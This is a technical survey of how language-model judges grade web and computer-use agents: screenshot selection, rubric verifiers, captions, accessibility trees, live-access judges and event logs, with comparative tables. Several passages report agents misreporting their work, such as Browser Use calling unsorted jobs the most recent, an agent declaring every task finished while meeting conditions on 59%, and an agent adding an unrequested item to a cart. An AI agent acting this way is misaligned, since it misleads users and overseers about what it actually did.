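Many papers report a success rate "on WebVoyager" and judge it with some version of the original method, but the versions differ in the number of screenshots, among other things. *Visual Test-time Scaling for GUI Agent Grounding* (Luo, Logeswaran and colleagues, 2025) calls a judge that reads the last 15 screenshots the "official evaluation setting". *Surfer 2* (Andreux, Bakler and colleagues, 2025) sends the last five to GPT-4o three times and takes the majority verdict. *FocusMem* (2026) also uses the last five.

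| Source | Screenshots | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | One, two, three or all; all for the main automatic results | GPT-4V judge; at most 15 steps; 643 tasks |
| Luo and colleagues | Last 15 | GPT-based judge; up to 100 steps in some experiments |
| Andreux and colleagues | Last five | Majority of three GPT-4o calls; 590 tasks; Google tasks moved to Bing |
| *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* | Last 15 | GPT-4o judge; 55 tasks removed and some dates updated |
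| *FocusMem* | Last five | At most 15 steps; an attempt without an answer by then fails automatically |

The figure of 15 probably comes from the original step limit. The last 15 screenshots cover essentially the whole attempt for WebVoyager's own agent, but when an agent takes 100 steps, a judge that follows the same rule doesn't receive the first 85.

Changing the number of screenshots a judge sees can move a score by as much as a real improvement in the agent. In WebVoyager's test, GPT-4V passed 47.7% of attempts when it saw one screenshot and 58.3% of the same attempts when it saw all of them. These results suggest that Surfer 2's score might go up if its judge saw more than five screenshots, but they aren't enough to predict how it would change.

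Taking a majority of three calls makes the verdict more stable, but all three calls receive the same five screenshots, so none of them can check a decisive page that came earlier. Surfer 2 also has its own judge, which reads recent screenshots and the proposed answer and sends the agent back to work if it finds a problem. A finished attempt has therefore usually passed a check similar to the final one, and the final judge may well miss the same errors.

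Andreux and colleagues report a success rate of 97.1%, against 93.9% for the best earlier system. They also estimate that language-model judges are wrong 5–10% of the time. The 3.2-point lead is smaller than that error rate, so it is weak evidence of a better agent unless the same judge scored both systems from the same inputs.

The judging model can matter as much as the screenshots. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* reports 64.5% for its agent, with GPT-4o as the judge because GPT-4V was no longer available. It compares this with WebVoyager's published scores of 57.1% for the agent built on GPT-4V and 55.5% for the one built on GPT-4o, both judged by GPT-4V. But He and colleagues had also scored those two agents with GPT-4o as the judge, at 63.0% and 64.1%. Against those scores, the new agent's lead shrinks from 7.4 and 9.0 points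 to 1.5 and 0.4. The tasks and websites had also changed in the meantime, so even these small gaps may not reflect a difference in the agents' abilities.

Comparisons within one paper are safer, because the same judge usually scores every system. Luo and colleagues tested a method that zooms in on part of the page when an action fails. The method raised the success rate of an agent built on Qwen2.5-VL-72B from 42.4% to 52.7%. Even within one paper, though, giving the judge a fixed number of screenshots can affect two systems differently. With another model, UI-TARS-72B, the method made attempts about 20% longer on average, so when an attempt ran past 15 steps, the judge received a smaller share of it.

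## Choosing which screenshots to keep: WebJudge and later verifiers

A judge that always receives the last 15 screenshots may receive irrelevant ones. WebJudge, which Xue and colleagues designed alongside Online-Mind2Web in 2025, instead has a language model examine each screenshot separately and uses only the relevant ones for the verdict.

### WebJudge step by step

WebJudge first asks a language model to extract the key points from the task description, which are the requirements it states explicitly. For a restaurant search, these might be the location and the minimum rating. At this stage the model has no information about the website or the agent's attempt.

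WebJudge then sends the model one screenshot at a time, along with the task and the key points. The model describes the page, explains whether the screenshot contains evidence needed to judge the task, and scores the screenshot from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps every screenshot whose score reaches a threshold, which Xue and colleagues set at 3.

For the verdict, the model receives the task, the key points, the full action history, the kept screenshots and the explanations it wrote when scoring them. WebJudge leaves the agent's final response out of this input, partly because agents often invent details in it. The model then writes out its reasoning and answers "success" or "failure".

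To apply this selection to the pajamas example, suppose the record has 12 screenshots, one of the starting page and one after each of the 11 browser actions. The key points would be roughly "boys' infant pajamas" and "price below $40". The run and the scores in this table are invented.

| Screenshot | What it shows | Score if the filter worked | Score if the click failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, steps 1 and 2 | Home page and search box | 1 | 1 |
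| Step 3 | Search results | 3 | 3 |
| Step 4 | Open price menu | 3 | 3 |
| Step 5 | Results with the "Under $40" tag, or without it | 5 | 2 |
| Steps 6 to 10 | More results | 2 | 2 |
| Step 11 | Four sets priced at $14 to $32 | 4 | 4 |

In the successful run, WebJudge keeps four of the 12 screenshots. The action history contains the click on "Under $40", and one of the kept screenshots shows the resulting tag, so the verdict should be "success".

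In the failed run, the page after step 5 looks like ordinary search results. The scoring prompt doesn't include the action history, so nothing in it indicates that the page should show a filter tag, and the screenshot could plausibly get a low score. WebJudge would then discard the best evidence of the failure. Its judge would be left with the click, the open menu and four low-priced sets of pajamas, which is little more than Autonomous Evaluation's judge receives.

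WebJudge could still reach the right verdict, because its prompt treats a filter with no confirmation or visible effect as not applied. But the same rule would fail the successful run if the page with the tag had scored 2. With a prompt this strict, losing a screenshot is more likely to make WebJudge fail a successful run than pass a failed one.

### The number of calls and WebJudge-7B

WebJudge makes one call per screenshot, plus one for the key points and one for the verdict. The pajamas run would take 14 calls, and an Operator attempt with 100 screenshots would take 102. The method reduces the number of images in the final call but not total image processing. In the successful pajamas run, the model processes 12 images for scoring and four of them again for the verdict, whereas a judge that receives all the screenshots at once processes each of the 12 only once.

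To cut the cost, Xue and colleagues trained a smaller scoring model, WebJudge-7B, from the open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It has to process every screenshot, but it is much cheaper to run than a large model. A large model still extracts the key points and gives the verdict, which takes two calls per attempt, however long the attempt is.

The training examples came from WebJudge's own scoring step, run with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3.7 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. WebJudge-7B therefore learned which screenshots those models rated as relevant, rather than which ones decided a human reviewer's verdict.

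Xue and colleagues trained WebJudge-7B on attempts by SeeAct, Browser Use and Claude Computer Use 3.5, and tested it on held-out attempts by Agent-E, Claude Computer Use 3.7 and Operator. On the held-out attempts, its agreement with human labels was 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points higher than when o4-mini also did the scoring. This is good evidence that the small model works for new agents, including Operator, whose attempts are very long. It is weaker evidence that the model works for new websites, because all six agents worked on the same 300 tasks.

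### Exact filters and compulsory sorting

WebJudge's prompt for Online-Mind2Web contains unusually specific rules. When a task gives a range of prices, years, or numbers of bedrooms, the agent's filter must match it exactly. An agent that filters for items under $25 fails a task that asks for items under $50, even though every result meets the request. When a task uses words such as "cheapest" or "most recent", the agent must use the website's sort or filter function.

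Under another rule, an agent fails if it types requirements into a search box when it should have used filters. In one case from Xue and colleagues, the task was to find the lowest-priced 27-to-32-inch Samsung or LG monitors with a 4K IPS display. Three agents each entered a single loose query, which can't guarantee that the results meet those requirements.

These rules are reasonable when the user wants to browse a complete set of results. A $25 limit hides everything between $25 and $50, and sorting is often the only practical way to find the cheapest item in a long list. The rules also agree with the human label for Operator's search for used Mercedes-Benz cars, which was marked as a failure because of its year filter.

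The prompt lists that error, a filter of 2001–2012 for a request of 2004–2012, as an example of a failure. Another example uses cars from before 2015, the same limit as in a benchmark task about used Audis. A correct verdict on either task is therefore weak evidence that WebJudge would catch a similar mistake elsewhere. Two tasks out of 300 can't have changed the overall agreement much, but the rest of the prompt may also reflect errors the team found in these attempts.

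Under the rules, an agent can fail even if it took a valid route. If a shop offers only the price bands $0–$25 and $25–$50, an agent with a $40 limit could select both and check each price, but no filter would match the task exactly. If a job site lists the newest jobs first by default, an agent can find the most recent job by opening the first result, without sorting anything.

The Online-Mind2Web prompt lets an agent skip a filter if the page already displays all available items, and it accepts a correct search that returns no results. The general-purpose version omits both provisions but keeps the exact-match and sorting rules. Xue and colleagues used that version on AgentRewardBench and found WebJudge too strict with o4-mini. WebJudge was less strict with GPT-4o, so the prompt wasn't the only cause.

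Correct sorting doesn't guarantee a correct choice either. Rosset and colleagues describe a task to find the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent set the right filters and sorted by price, but chose a car even though the results showed a cheaper one. A human annotator initially trusted the result because the search looked methodical. WebJudge doesn't receive the final response, so it could catch this error only if the action history or a kept screenshot showed which car the agent had chosen.

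### What WebJudge can lose

The scoring and the verdict both use the extracted key points, so an extraction error affects both. If the model overlooks a requirement, screenshots relevant to it may score low. The final call still includes the full task, but it may lack the images needed to check that requirement.

The extraction prompt's instructions also conflict somewhat. The model must not add unstated requirements, but it must turn every "cheapest" or "newest" into a sorting requirement. If the site has no sort function, WebJudge starts with a key point that no agent can satisfy.

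Scoring each screenshot in isolation can also miss evidence that consists of a change between two pages. A shopping cart with two items may look normal unless it is compared with the previous screenshot, which shows that the cart already contained one. Unrequested actions are also easy to miss, because the key points list only what the user wanted. A page where the agent adds an extended warranty may seem irrelevant to a task about buying a camera. The action history still records the click, but its description may not make clear what the agent bought.

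It is unclear how many screenshots WebJudge keeps. Xue and colleagues describe a threshold and no maximum. Rosset and colleagues list a maximum of five in a table but write elsewhere that WebJudge ranks the top 30 to 50. With a limit of five, WebJudge could discard necessary evidence from an attempt that met six requirements on six different pages, even if every relevant screenshot scored 5.

*Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (Xue, Liao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUAJudge, a version of WebJudge for desktop software. CUAJudge always compares the initial and final states, and it must cite specific screenshots and actions for its decision on each key point. On 1,444 desktop attempts, it agreed with rule-based tests 87.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% for WebJudge. Comparing the two states suits tasks such as editing a slide, but it would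 help less with the pajamas task, where the final page looks much the same whether or not the filter worked.

### The Universal Verifier

In April 2026, Rosset and colleagues presented the Universal Verifier, which selects screenshots separately for each requirement. It takes the task, the screenshots, the full action history and the final response as input. The final response lets it check what the agent told the user, which WebJudge can't do, but makes it harder to apply to agents such as SeeAct that don't return one.

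The verifier first writes a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, using only the task description. It does not see the agent's actions at this stage because earlier versions, which wrote and scored the rubric in one call, tended to fit the criteria to what the agent had done. It then scores the rubric once from the action history, before using any screenshots.

It then rates each screenshot against every criterion and selects the *k* highest-rated screenshots for each criterion, where *k* is 5 in a typical example from the paper. WebJudge gives each screenshot a single score, which can leave a requirement with no screenshots, whereas this method selects some for every requirement.

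The verifier analyzes the selected screenshots more closely, then scores the rubric again with that evidence. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's account, the verifier relies on the screenshot. The verifier also checks separately for harmful actions that the rubric doesn't cover. For example, in one attempt, the user asked the agent to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor, and the agent also added the sensor to the shopping cart.

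This selection can still drop the decisive screenshot in the failed pajamas run. When several screenshots tie, the verifier keeps the later ones, as more up to date. The screenshots after steps 6 to 11 all show pajamas with prices. If they scored as high on the price criterion as the one after step 5, they would fill all five places and the one after step 5 would be dropped.

The verifier also needs more calls than WebJudge. For an attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria, in which the verifier selected ten different screenshots, Rosset and colleagues counted 65 calls. Three calls prepared the rubric and scored it from the actions, 47 rated the screenshots, ten analysed the ten selected, and five covered the remaining checks and the verdicts. WebJudge would have needed 49 calls. The verifier can make most of its calls in parallel, so the delay grows less than the cost.

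### Separate verdicts on process and outcome

The Universal Verifier gives a process score for how well the agent worked and separately judges whether the user got what they wanted. The process score is points earned divided by points available, counting only the criteria that apply.

One task was to find the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight from Singapore to Langkawi on given dates, or to report that no flights were available. The agent earned 2 of 2 points for running the search, 7 of 7 for checking whether direct flights existed, and 1 of 4 for reporting the seat price. Its process score was 10/13, or 77%, just under the 80% pass mark that Rosset and colleagues use when comparing the score with human labels. If there had been no direct flights, the last criterion would not have counted and the same search would have scored 9/9.

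The outcome verdict depends on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that is blocked by a login page and clearly reports this can get full marks for process but still fail on outcome. The guidelines allow small discrepancies, such as rounding $5.95 to $6, but not an unrequested purchase.

Bad rubrics cause the same kind of error as bad key points in WebJudge. One task involved finding an event in Nashville on Eventbrite and songs by the performers on Spotify. An earlier version of the verifier used a rubric that required ticket information and links to the event and songs. The user had requested none of these, and the agent failed with 5 points out of 9. The current prompt includes an instruction to list only what the task requires. Rosset and colleagues informally estimate that better rubrics account for about half of the verifier's improvement in kappa.

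### Agreement with humans and false positives

Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier with the WebVoyager judge and WebJudge on two sets of attempts by Fara-7B, the small Microsoft agent. In-house experts labelled 140 attempts at tasks from WebTailBench, another web benchmark, and outside annotators labelled 106 attempts at Online-Mind2Web tasks. The table gives the outcome results.

| Judge and model | Kappa (140) | False positives (140) | False negatives (140) | Kappa (106) | False positives (106) | False negatives (106) |
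|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

The published error rates imply that 17 of the 106 attempts succeeded and 89 failed. Of those 89 failures, the WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o wrongly marked about 53 as successes, WebJudge with o4-mini about 36, and the Universal Verifier about 7. But the Universal Verifier rejected nearly a third of the real successes in both sets.

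Neither set gives a fully independent test. The team developed the verifier on the 140 in-house attempts, so its prompts probably fit those labels better than they would fit new ones. For the 106 outside attempts, the table uses labels that annotators gave after seeing the Universal Verifier's verdicts and reasoning. Against the labels they had given beforehand, the verifier's kappa was only 0.39 and it missed 62% of the successes, though its false-positive rate was still low, at 5%.

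This matters for the paper's claim that the verifier agrees with humans about as often as humans agree with each other. Before the annotators saw the verifier's output, they agreed with one another (kappa 0.57) much more closely than the verifier agreed with them (0.39). The revised labels may also favour the verifier over the other two judges, whose reasoning the annotators never saw.

WebJudge's poor result on the 106 attempts also reflects what the labels measure. The annotators who labeled these attempts judged whether the user got a correct answer, while the original Online-Mind2Web annotators didn't see the agent's response. WebJudge agreed with the new labels 64% of the time. On other agents' attempts, it agreed with the original labels about 86% of the time.

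Rosset and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from the verifier's design, because giving the older judges GPT-5.2 improved their kappa only modestly or reduced it. Their other experiments partly support this conclusion. On the 140 attempts, the Universal Verifier running entirely on o4-mini reached a kappa of 0.59, against 0.44 for WebJudge with the same model. With GPT-4o it reached 0.53, against 0.31 for the WebVoyager judge.

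However, its false-positive rate was 15% with o4-mini and 36% with GPT-4o. The near-zero rate therefore depends on the newer model as well as the design. The paper at one point credits the screenshot scoring, but no experiment changes only that part. The rubric, the two rounds of scoring and the use of the final response also differ from WebJudge's.

The team also ran the verifier on a larger set of attempts without human labels. For an agent built on GPT-5, the success rate on WebVoyager was 90.6% according to the benchmark's own judge and 71.0% according to the Universal Verifier's outcome verdicts. On Online-Mind2Web, the rates were 62.0% and 48.6%, respectively. The paper calculates false-positive rates of 72% and 49% for the two older judges by treating the Universal Verifier's verdicts as correct. Since that verifier rejects many real successes, the judges' true false-positive rates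 are probably lower.

### Verifiers that request screenshots as they go

Newer designs let the judge look at some evidence before deciding what else it needs. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) begins by testing why extra screenshots hurt. When the decisive screenshot was always included, adding other screenshots from the same attempt lowered F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, but adding noise images that used the same number of tokens did not. This suggests that the main problem is similar pages competing for attention, rather than the length of the input.

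SeekJudge therefore builds a text timeline of the attempt. For each step, a model compares the screenshots before and after the action and describes what changed. A second model reads the timeline, picks one screenshot and writes a specific question about it, and can repeat this up to eight times. In the failed pajamas run, the timeline could record that the click on "Under $40" had no effect, which WebJudge can't do because it scores each screenshot separately. If the timeline omits that detail, though, the second model may never check it.

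When both used Qwen3-VL-8B, SeekJudge reached an F1 of 71.3 on a set of difficult attempts, compared with 66.7 for CUAJudge. SeekJudge recognised far more of the successes, but its precision was only 56.6%, compared with 72.0% for CUAJudge. That would make it a worse choice for keeping failed attempts out of training data.

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a judge that starts with only the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's operations, and requests earlier screenshots if it can't decide from these. This saves work on easy cases. In the failed pajamas run, however, four cheap sets on the last page might look conclusive, and the judge would then stop before seeing the page that mattered.

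*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also changes when the judge writes its rubric. Its verifier first looks through the recording to learn how the software works and where evidence might be. This could prevent the rubric from requiring a sort on a site that has no sort function, but it brings back the risk that led Rosset and colleagues to write rubrics without seeing the attempt. VeriCUA limits that risk by making a criterion mandatory only if the user's instruction justifies it.

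The verifier then searches forward through the recording for evidence of success and backward for evidence against it. When both used Gemini 3 Flash, it judged 82.7% of WebArena attempts correctly, compared with 81.3% for CUAJudge. On a set of difficult attempts from several platforms, it was correct on 70.4%, compared with 63.4% for CUAJudge. Its search was inconclusive on 23% of the WebArena attempts, and for those it used an ordinary verdict from a single call.

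Whether this kind of search helps also depends on the model. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda et al., 2026) tested judges on recordings of people doing long desktop tasks, with a median of 121 steps. It created failures by pairing a recording with a slightly different instruction, so the work looked complete but didn't match the request. Some judges received the whole recording at once, and others used tools to choose which screenshots to open.

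| Model | Whole recording | Choosing with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% |

The figures are balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and on failures, for the harder part of the benchmark. Choosing screenshots helped GPT-5.5 a great deal, made almost no difference to Gemini and hurt Qwen. The two setups also differed in how they managed the model's context, so selection alone may not explain the changes. Qwen's whole recording was also compressed by merging screenshots into two-by-two grids, but Qwen still did better with it than when it chose screenshots itself.

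## Page text, captions and live access in place of screenshots or beside them

Even with better-selected screenshots, a judge has to read images. It can instead receive the page as text, either as a description that another model writes or as the browser's accessibility tree. It can also return to the site or program after the attempt and inspect the result.

### Captions from a separate model

Pan and colleagues built two versions of their judge. In one, GPT-4V reads the last screenshot directly. In the other, a vision model (the captioner) describes the screenshot, and a language model that receives no images (the reasoner) gives the verdict based on the description, the task and the action history. Researchers can run this caption-based version on their own computers with open-weight models, which costs less than using GPT-4V. When a verdict looks wrong, they can also check the description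 to see which model made the mistake.

The reasoner can't recover anything the description omits, and open-weight vision models of the time wrote poor descriptions. Pan and colleagues therefore had GPT-4V describe screenshots of websites, Android phones and iPhones. They fixed or discarded descriptions with obvious errors and trained the open-weight model Qwen-VL-Chat on the 1,263 that remained. To reduce invented details, they also gave the captioner the text that a text-recognition program extracted from each screenshot.

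The captioner does not receive the task. Pan and colleagues found that a captioner that knew the task invented more details, such as page features that would have been relevant but weren't on the screen. In the pajamas example, it might describe an "Under $40" tag that never appeared, and the reasoner would have no image to check this against. WebJudge also describes screenshots with the task in view, but its final call includes the kept images, so it can still catch a false description.

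Withholding the task has a cost too. The captioner can't tell which details matter, so it has to describe everything.

| Judge | Agreement on WebArena | Agreement on Android |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, reading the screenshot | 80.6% | 90.6% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, reading the screenshot | 68.0% | 70.2% |
| Captioner with Mixtral as reasoner | 74.4% | 92.9% |
| Captioner with GPT-4 as reasoner | 82.1% | 89.8% |

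The judges were scored against WebArena's hand-written tests and, on Android, against human verdicts. The gap between 82.1% and 80.6% is about 12 of WebArena's 812 tasks, and GPT-4V did slightly better on Android, so using captions and reading screenshots directly worked about equally well. On WebArena, all four judges scored below the roughly 85% that a judge would get by always answering "failure".

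With open-weight models, the caption-based design did much better than the one that read screenshots directly. Some of that gain may come from Mixtral's reasoning or the captioner's extra training, neither of which Qwen-VL-Chat had when it judged screenshots by itself.

Another difference between the prompts complicates the comparison. Both tell the judge to check the agent's final response on information-seeking tasks, but only GPT-4V's prompt has a slot for that response. The reasoner could check the response only if it happened to appear in the action history.

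An incorrect caption can mislead the reasoner. In one case, the screenshot showed travel times by car and by public transport, but the caption left out the driving time and labelled the public transport time as the driving time. The reasoner could not detect this mistake, whereas GPT-4V read the screenshot correctly.

Pan and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts from each judge on WebArena and attributed only about 10% of the caption-based judges' errors to information missing from the caption. They attributed about 50% of the errors with GPT-4 and 70% with Mixtral to faulty reasoning. In one case, the task required a price from a cancelled order, but the page was cluttered and Mixtral accepted a price that didn't belong to one. GPT-4 got this right, so the error came from Mixtral's reasoning.

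Captions also make some actions impossible to interpret. An agent that works from images may record a click as a pair of screen coordinates, and a reasoner that has only a description of the page can't tell what was clicked. Pan and colleagues left this problem for later work.

For AgentRewardBench, Lù and colleagues reran the caption and screenshot versions with GPT-4o in every role. Overall, F1 was 69.7 with captions and 69.5 with the screenshot. On VisualWebArena, where tasks depend on pictures, replacing the screenshot with captions lowered F1 from 69.2 to 62.6. Some of these tasks require a detail, such as which television has the widest bezel, that a general description of the page could easily omit. On the business software of WorkArena++, captions raised F1 from 40.5 to 51.8.

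### What an accessibility tree contains

An accessibility tree lists a page's headings, links, buttons and form fields, with their labels and often their current state, such as whether a box is ticked. The judge can read it without a vision model, and small fonts don't matter.

A tree can also cover parts of the page outside the visible area. In the pajamas example, the tree of the last page would probably still list the "Under $40" tag after the agent had scrolled past it. A judge given only that tree could then tell the successful run from the failed one, which Autonomous Evaluation's judge could not do with a screenshot of the visible area. This would not work if the site removed items from the page as the user scrolled.

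However, a tree contains little about pictures or layout. It may include a product photo's label, if the site supplies one, but not what the photo shows. One task in AgentRewardBench asks for the item in the second row and second column of a page, but a plain list of the items in order doesn't show how many fit in a row.

### GPT-4o mini with the tree, the screenshot, both or neither

To compare these inputs directly, Lù and colleagues gave a GPT-4o mini judge four versions of the evidence about the final page. The prompt also listed the URL, the action and the agent's reasoning for every step.

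| Evidence about the final page | Precision | Recall | F1 | Failures passed per 100 real successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree and screenshot | 62.1% | 81.7% | 70.6 | 50 |
| Tree only | 61.5% | 86.1% | 71.7 | 54 |
| Screenshot only | 64.5% | 78.3% | 70.8 | 43 |
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% | 66.7 | 48 |

The last column follows from precision and recall. If a judge recognises *R* of every 100 real successes with precision *P*, it also passes *R*(1/*P* − 1) failures.

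Adding the tree to a prompt with no page evidence led the judge to recognise 12 more successes but also to pass six more failures. Adding the screenshot instead led it to recognise only four more successes but to pass five fewer failures. In this test, the tree mainly made the judge more lenient, while the screenshot helped it tell successes from failures.

With both inputs, precision and recall fell between the values for each input alone, and F1 was 70.6, which is 0.2 below the score with the screenshot alone. The second view of the page therefore brought no measurable benefit. Lù and colleagues conclude that the additional information distracted the judge, but the difference in F1 is too small to show that using both inputs is worse.

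One likely reason is that the tree and the screenshot describe the same final page, so neither helps if the decisive evidence appeared on an earlier page. Another is that the judge was given the agent's own account of events in every version, which can mislead it whatever the page shows.

In the same response, the judge also answered whether the agent kept repeating actions without making progress. These answers are stronger evidence of distraction, because the list of actions is usually enough to identify such loops. The judge caught 59.1% of the attempts with loops when it had no page evidence, 46.4% with the tree, 18.5% with the screenshot and 16.8% with both. GPT-4o caught more than 96% with either the tree or the screenshot, so the weakness may be specific to the smaller model.

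The judge's F1 of 66.7 with no page evidence is surprisingly high, but the URLs, reasoning and actions in its prompt can all reveal what was on the pages. The score is also only slightly better than that of a rule that passes every attempt the agent ended itself. On the full benchmark, that rule passes 595 attempts, including 312 of the 356 real successes, which gives an F1 of 65.6. The judge was more precise than the rule, and evidence about the final page added only four or five points to its score.

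Larger judges also had higher recall with the tree than with the screenshot, by 2.8 points for GPT-4o, 3.7 for Qwen2.5-VL and 5.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while precision changed by less than two points. Even on VisualWebArena, GPT-4o's F1 was higher with the tree (72.7) than with the screenshot (69.9), perhaps because the agent's reasoning, which the judge also receives, describes the pictures. Lù and colleagues did not report results for these larger models with both inputs or with neither, so it is unclear whether a stronger judge would do better with both.

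### Missing trees, long trees and a hybrid

Xue and colleagues object that some agents and websites don't provide an accessibility tree. If evaluators run the browser themselves, they can usually record one even for an agent that works only from screenshots. For an agent such as Operator, which runs in its developer's remote browser, they may get only images. Some sites also draw maps or charts as a single graphic, and the tree may then contain little of what the user sees.

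Trees can also use many tokens. Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, report that the tree of a page with many interactive elements can exceed 30,000 tokens, as many as 25 screenshots at AgentTrek's figure of 1,200 tokens each. They truncate the agent's input when it exceeds about 57,000 tokens. A judge with a smaller limit would have to truncate a long tree too, and might lose the part it needs.

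Their own judge, which runs on Gemini 3 Pro, combines the first and last screenshots with the final tree and each step's URL, action and reasoning. The first screenshot can help answer questions that the last page leaves open, such as whether an item was already in the shopping cart when the agent started.

The judge also receives a hint about what a successful result should look like, for example that the user's comment appears on a certain page. Removing the hints changed 632 of 2,968 verdicts (21%), even though the evidence from the attempts was the same.

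Lù and Reddy used this judge to select training data and did not measure its false positives against human labels. They also did not compare the hybrid with versions given only the tree or only the screenshots, so their results don't show whether combining the two helps.

### A judge that acts in the environment

A judge that sees only a stored record can't check anything the record left out. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests judges that can look for the missing information themselves. It has 516 attempts at 155 tasks in three areas: answering search questions, working with files and databases, and working in PowerPoint, Word and Excel. It is a useful test of live access, though it doesn't cover the kind of browsing attempts in Online-Mind2Web.

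For tasks involving files, databases and office software, the evaluation first replays the agent's recorded actions in a fresh copy of the environment. The judge can then use tools to inspect the final state by opening files, querying the database or operating the program. For search questions, the judge visits web pages. To check an answer about films released on the same day in China and the United States, it opened the sources behind the answer and confirmed that *The Beekeeper* was released in both countries on 12 January 2024.

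| Judge model | F1, reading the record only | F1, with tools and live access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1 | not reported |

Live access raised F1 by about 13 points for both models that had it. With tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 2.3 points above the best judge without them, but GPT-5 mini still scored below Gemini 3 Pro, which had no tools. These results only partly support Shi and colleagues' claim that their judges with tools consistently outperform the best judges without them. A stronger model can therefore improve F1 as much as live access does.

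The improvement varied widely by task. GPT-5 mini gained 31 points on PowerPoint tasks but less than two on database tasks. Shi and colleagues describe the records for office tasks as raw sequences of actions, so a judge without tools probably had little direct evidence of what the finished slides looked like. The PowerPoint gain therefore doesn't show that live access is better than a good final screenshot.

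Live access also did little to prevent some false positives. On file tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 passed about 49% of failed attempts with or without tools. The improvement came from wrongly rejecting fewer successful attempts, 9% with tools compared with 30% without.

A judge that can look anywhere still has to interpret what it finds. DeepSeek-V3.2 misread tool output in roughly 40–67% of its errors, depending on the type of task. In most of the others, it had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion.

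One task was to move all files with duplicate content into a separate folder. The agent left one copy of each in the original folder, which the benchmark counts as a failure. The judge compared the files, found the remaining copies and considered the strict reading, but accepted the agent's more lenient one and passed the attempt.

Shi and colleagues also tested the judge with the accessibility tree, screenshots or both from the live office programs. Screenshots alone worked best for Word, and both together worked best for Excel. For PowerPoint, the tree alone did about as well as both. Each program has only 24 to 42 attempts, so the differences are uncertain, but they again suggest that adding an input does not always help.

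### Why live access is hard on real websites

The judge needs an environment that evaluators can restore. Shi and colleagues kept only office tasks that reached the same final state each time they repeated the actions, and they gave each attempt at them its own copy of the computer. Separate copies also prevent one judge's actions from changing the evidence another judge sees.

Most live websites don't allow this. Repeating a purchase would place a second order, and a table the agent reserved may no longer be available. Shi and colleagues excluded shopping and travel, both common topics for web agents, from their search questions because prices and links change too quickly.

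Repeating the actions can also hide a failure. In the failed pajamas run, the click on "Under $40" might work the second time. The judge would then see a correctly filtered page and pass the run.

A judge can use live access to the open web to check facts that rarely change, such as a film's release date, but not to find out what was in a user's shopping cart last Tuesday.

### Checks on events from the page

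Evaluators who control the website can avoid using a judge model. For *WebPageBench*, Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026) built six mock websites that log meaningful events, such as a user adding an item to the basket. Each of the 152 tasks lists the events that must appear in the log, and a program checks for them.

One task is to buy an economy ticket from Moscow to St Petersburg for one passenger. The log must contain seven events: choosing the departure city, the destination, the date, the train and the fare, adding the ticket to the basket, and paying successfully. An agent that gets only the fare wrong satisfies six of the seven conditions and fails the task.

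The events record what the site registered, rather than what the agent tried to do. If Macy's logged an event for each filter in this way, the failed pajamas run would be easy to identify, because the click on "Under $40" would have produced no event. The log also covers intermediate steps, which a check of the final state can miss. It doesn't depend on the page's appearance, so a calendar and a text field produce the same event for the same date. This avoids one weakness of WebCanvas, whose checks can fail when a site changes its page elements.

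An agent's own claim of completion can be unreliable. In the logs, GPT-5.6 Luna, running in the OpenManus agent framework, declared every task finished but met the conditions on only 59%. Gemini 3.8 Flash, running in the OpenHands framework, gave no completion signal in 18 of its 87 successes. A rule that passed every attempt the agent declared finished would overestimate Luna's success rate by 41 percentage points and miss about a fifth of Gemini's successes.

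Event checks also have gaps. Emelyanov and colleagues don't check the order of events, and they haven't tested whether an agent could produce the right events without understanding the task. Since the conditions mostly specify what must happen, an agent could probably add an unrelated item to the basket and still pass. The checks can't detect a wrong answer in the agent's message to the user, because that message isn't an event on the page.

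The main limit is that someone has to build the logging into the site. Emelyanov and colleagues could add it because they wrote all six sites, but people evaluating agents on the 136 live websites in Online-Mind2Web can't.

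## The action history

An action history lists what the agent did and, unlike an event log, doesn't require control of the website. It keeps the order of the steps and the exact text the agent typed, and it includes steps whose effects are no longer visible on the screen. It can also show that the agent skipped a necessary step.

Pan and colleagues use this in the prompt for their WebArena judge. On tasks that ask for information, the judge must consider whether the agent's actions were sufficient. The prompt's example is a request for the top-searched items in a shop, where the agent should order the items by number of searches and has probably failed if it doesn't. In one of their runs, the agent left out an ordering step and the judge detected the omission. A missing ordering step is hard to see from the last page alone, because an unsorted list also has items at the top.

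Agents make the same mistake on live websites. Xue and colleagues describe a task to find the most recent full-time jobs in medical health and safety. The agent Browser Use never sorted the results but told the user that the jobs it listed were the most recent.

However, a missing step doesn't prove failure. The site may already sort results in the right order, or the agent may open a URL that includes the sort order. Pan and colleagues' prompt allows for such cases by describing failure as likely, but WebJudge's sorting rule doesn't allow for them.

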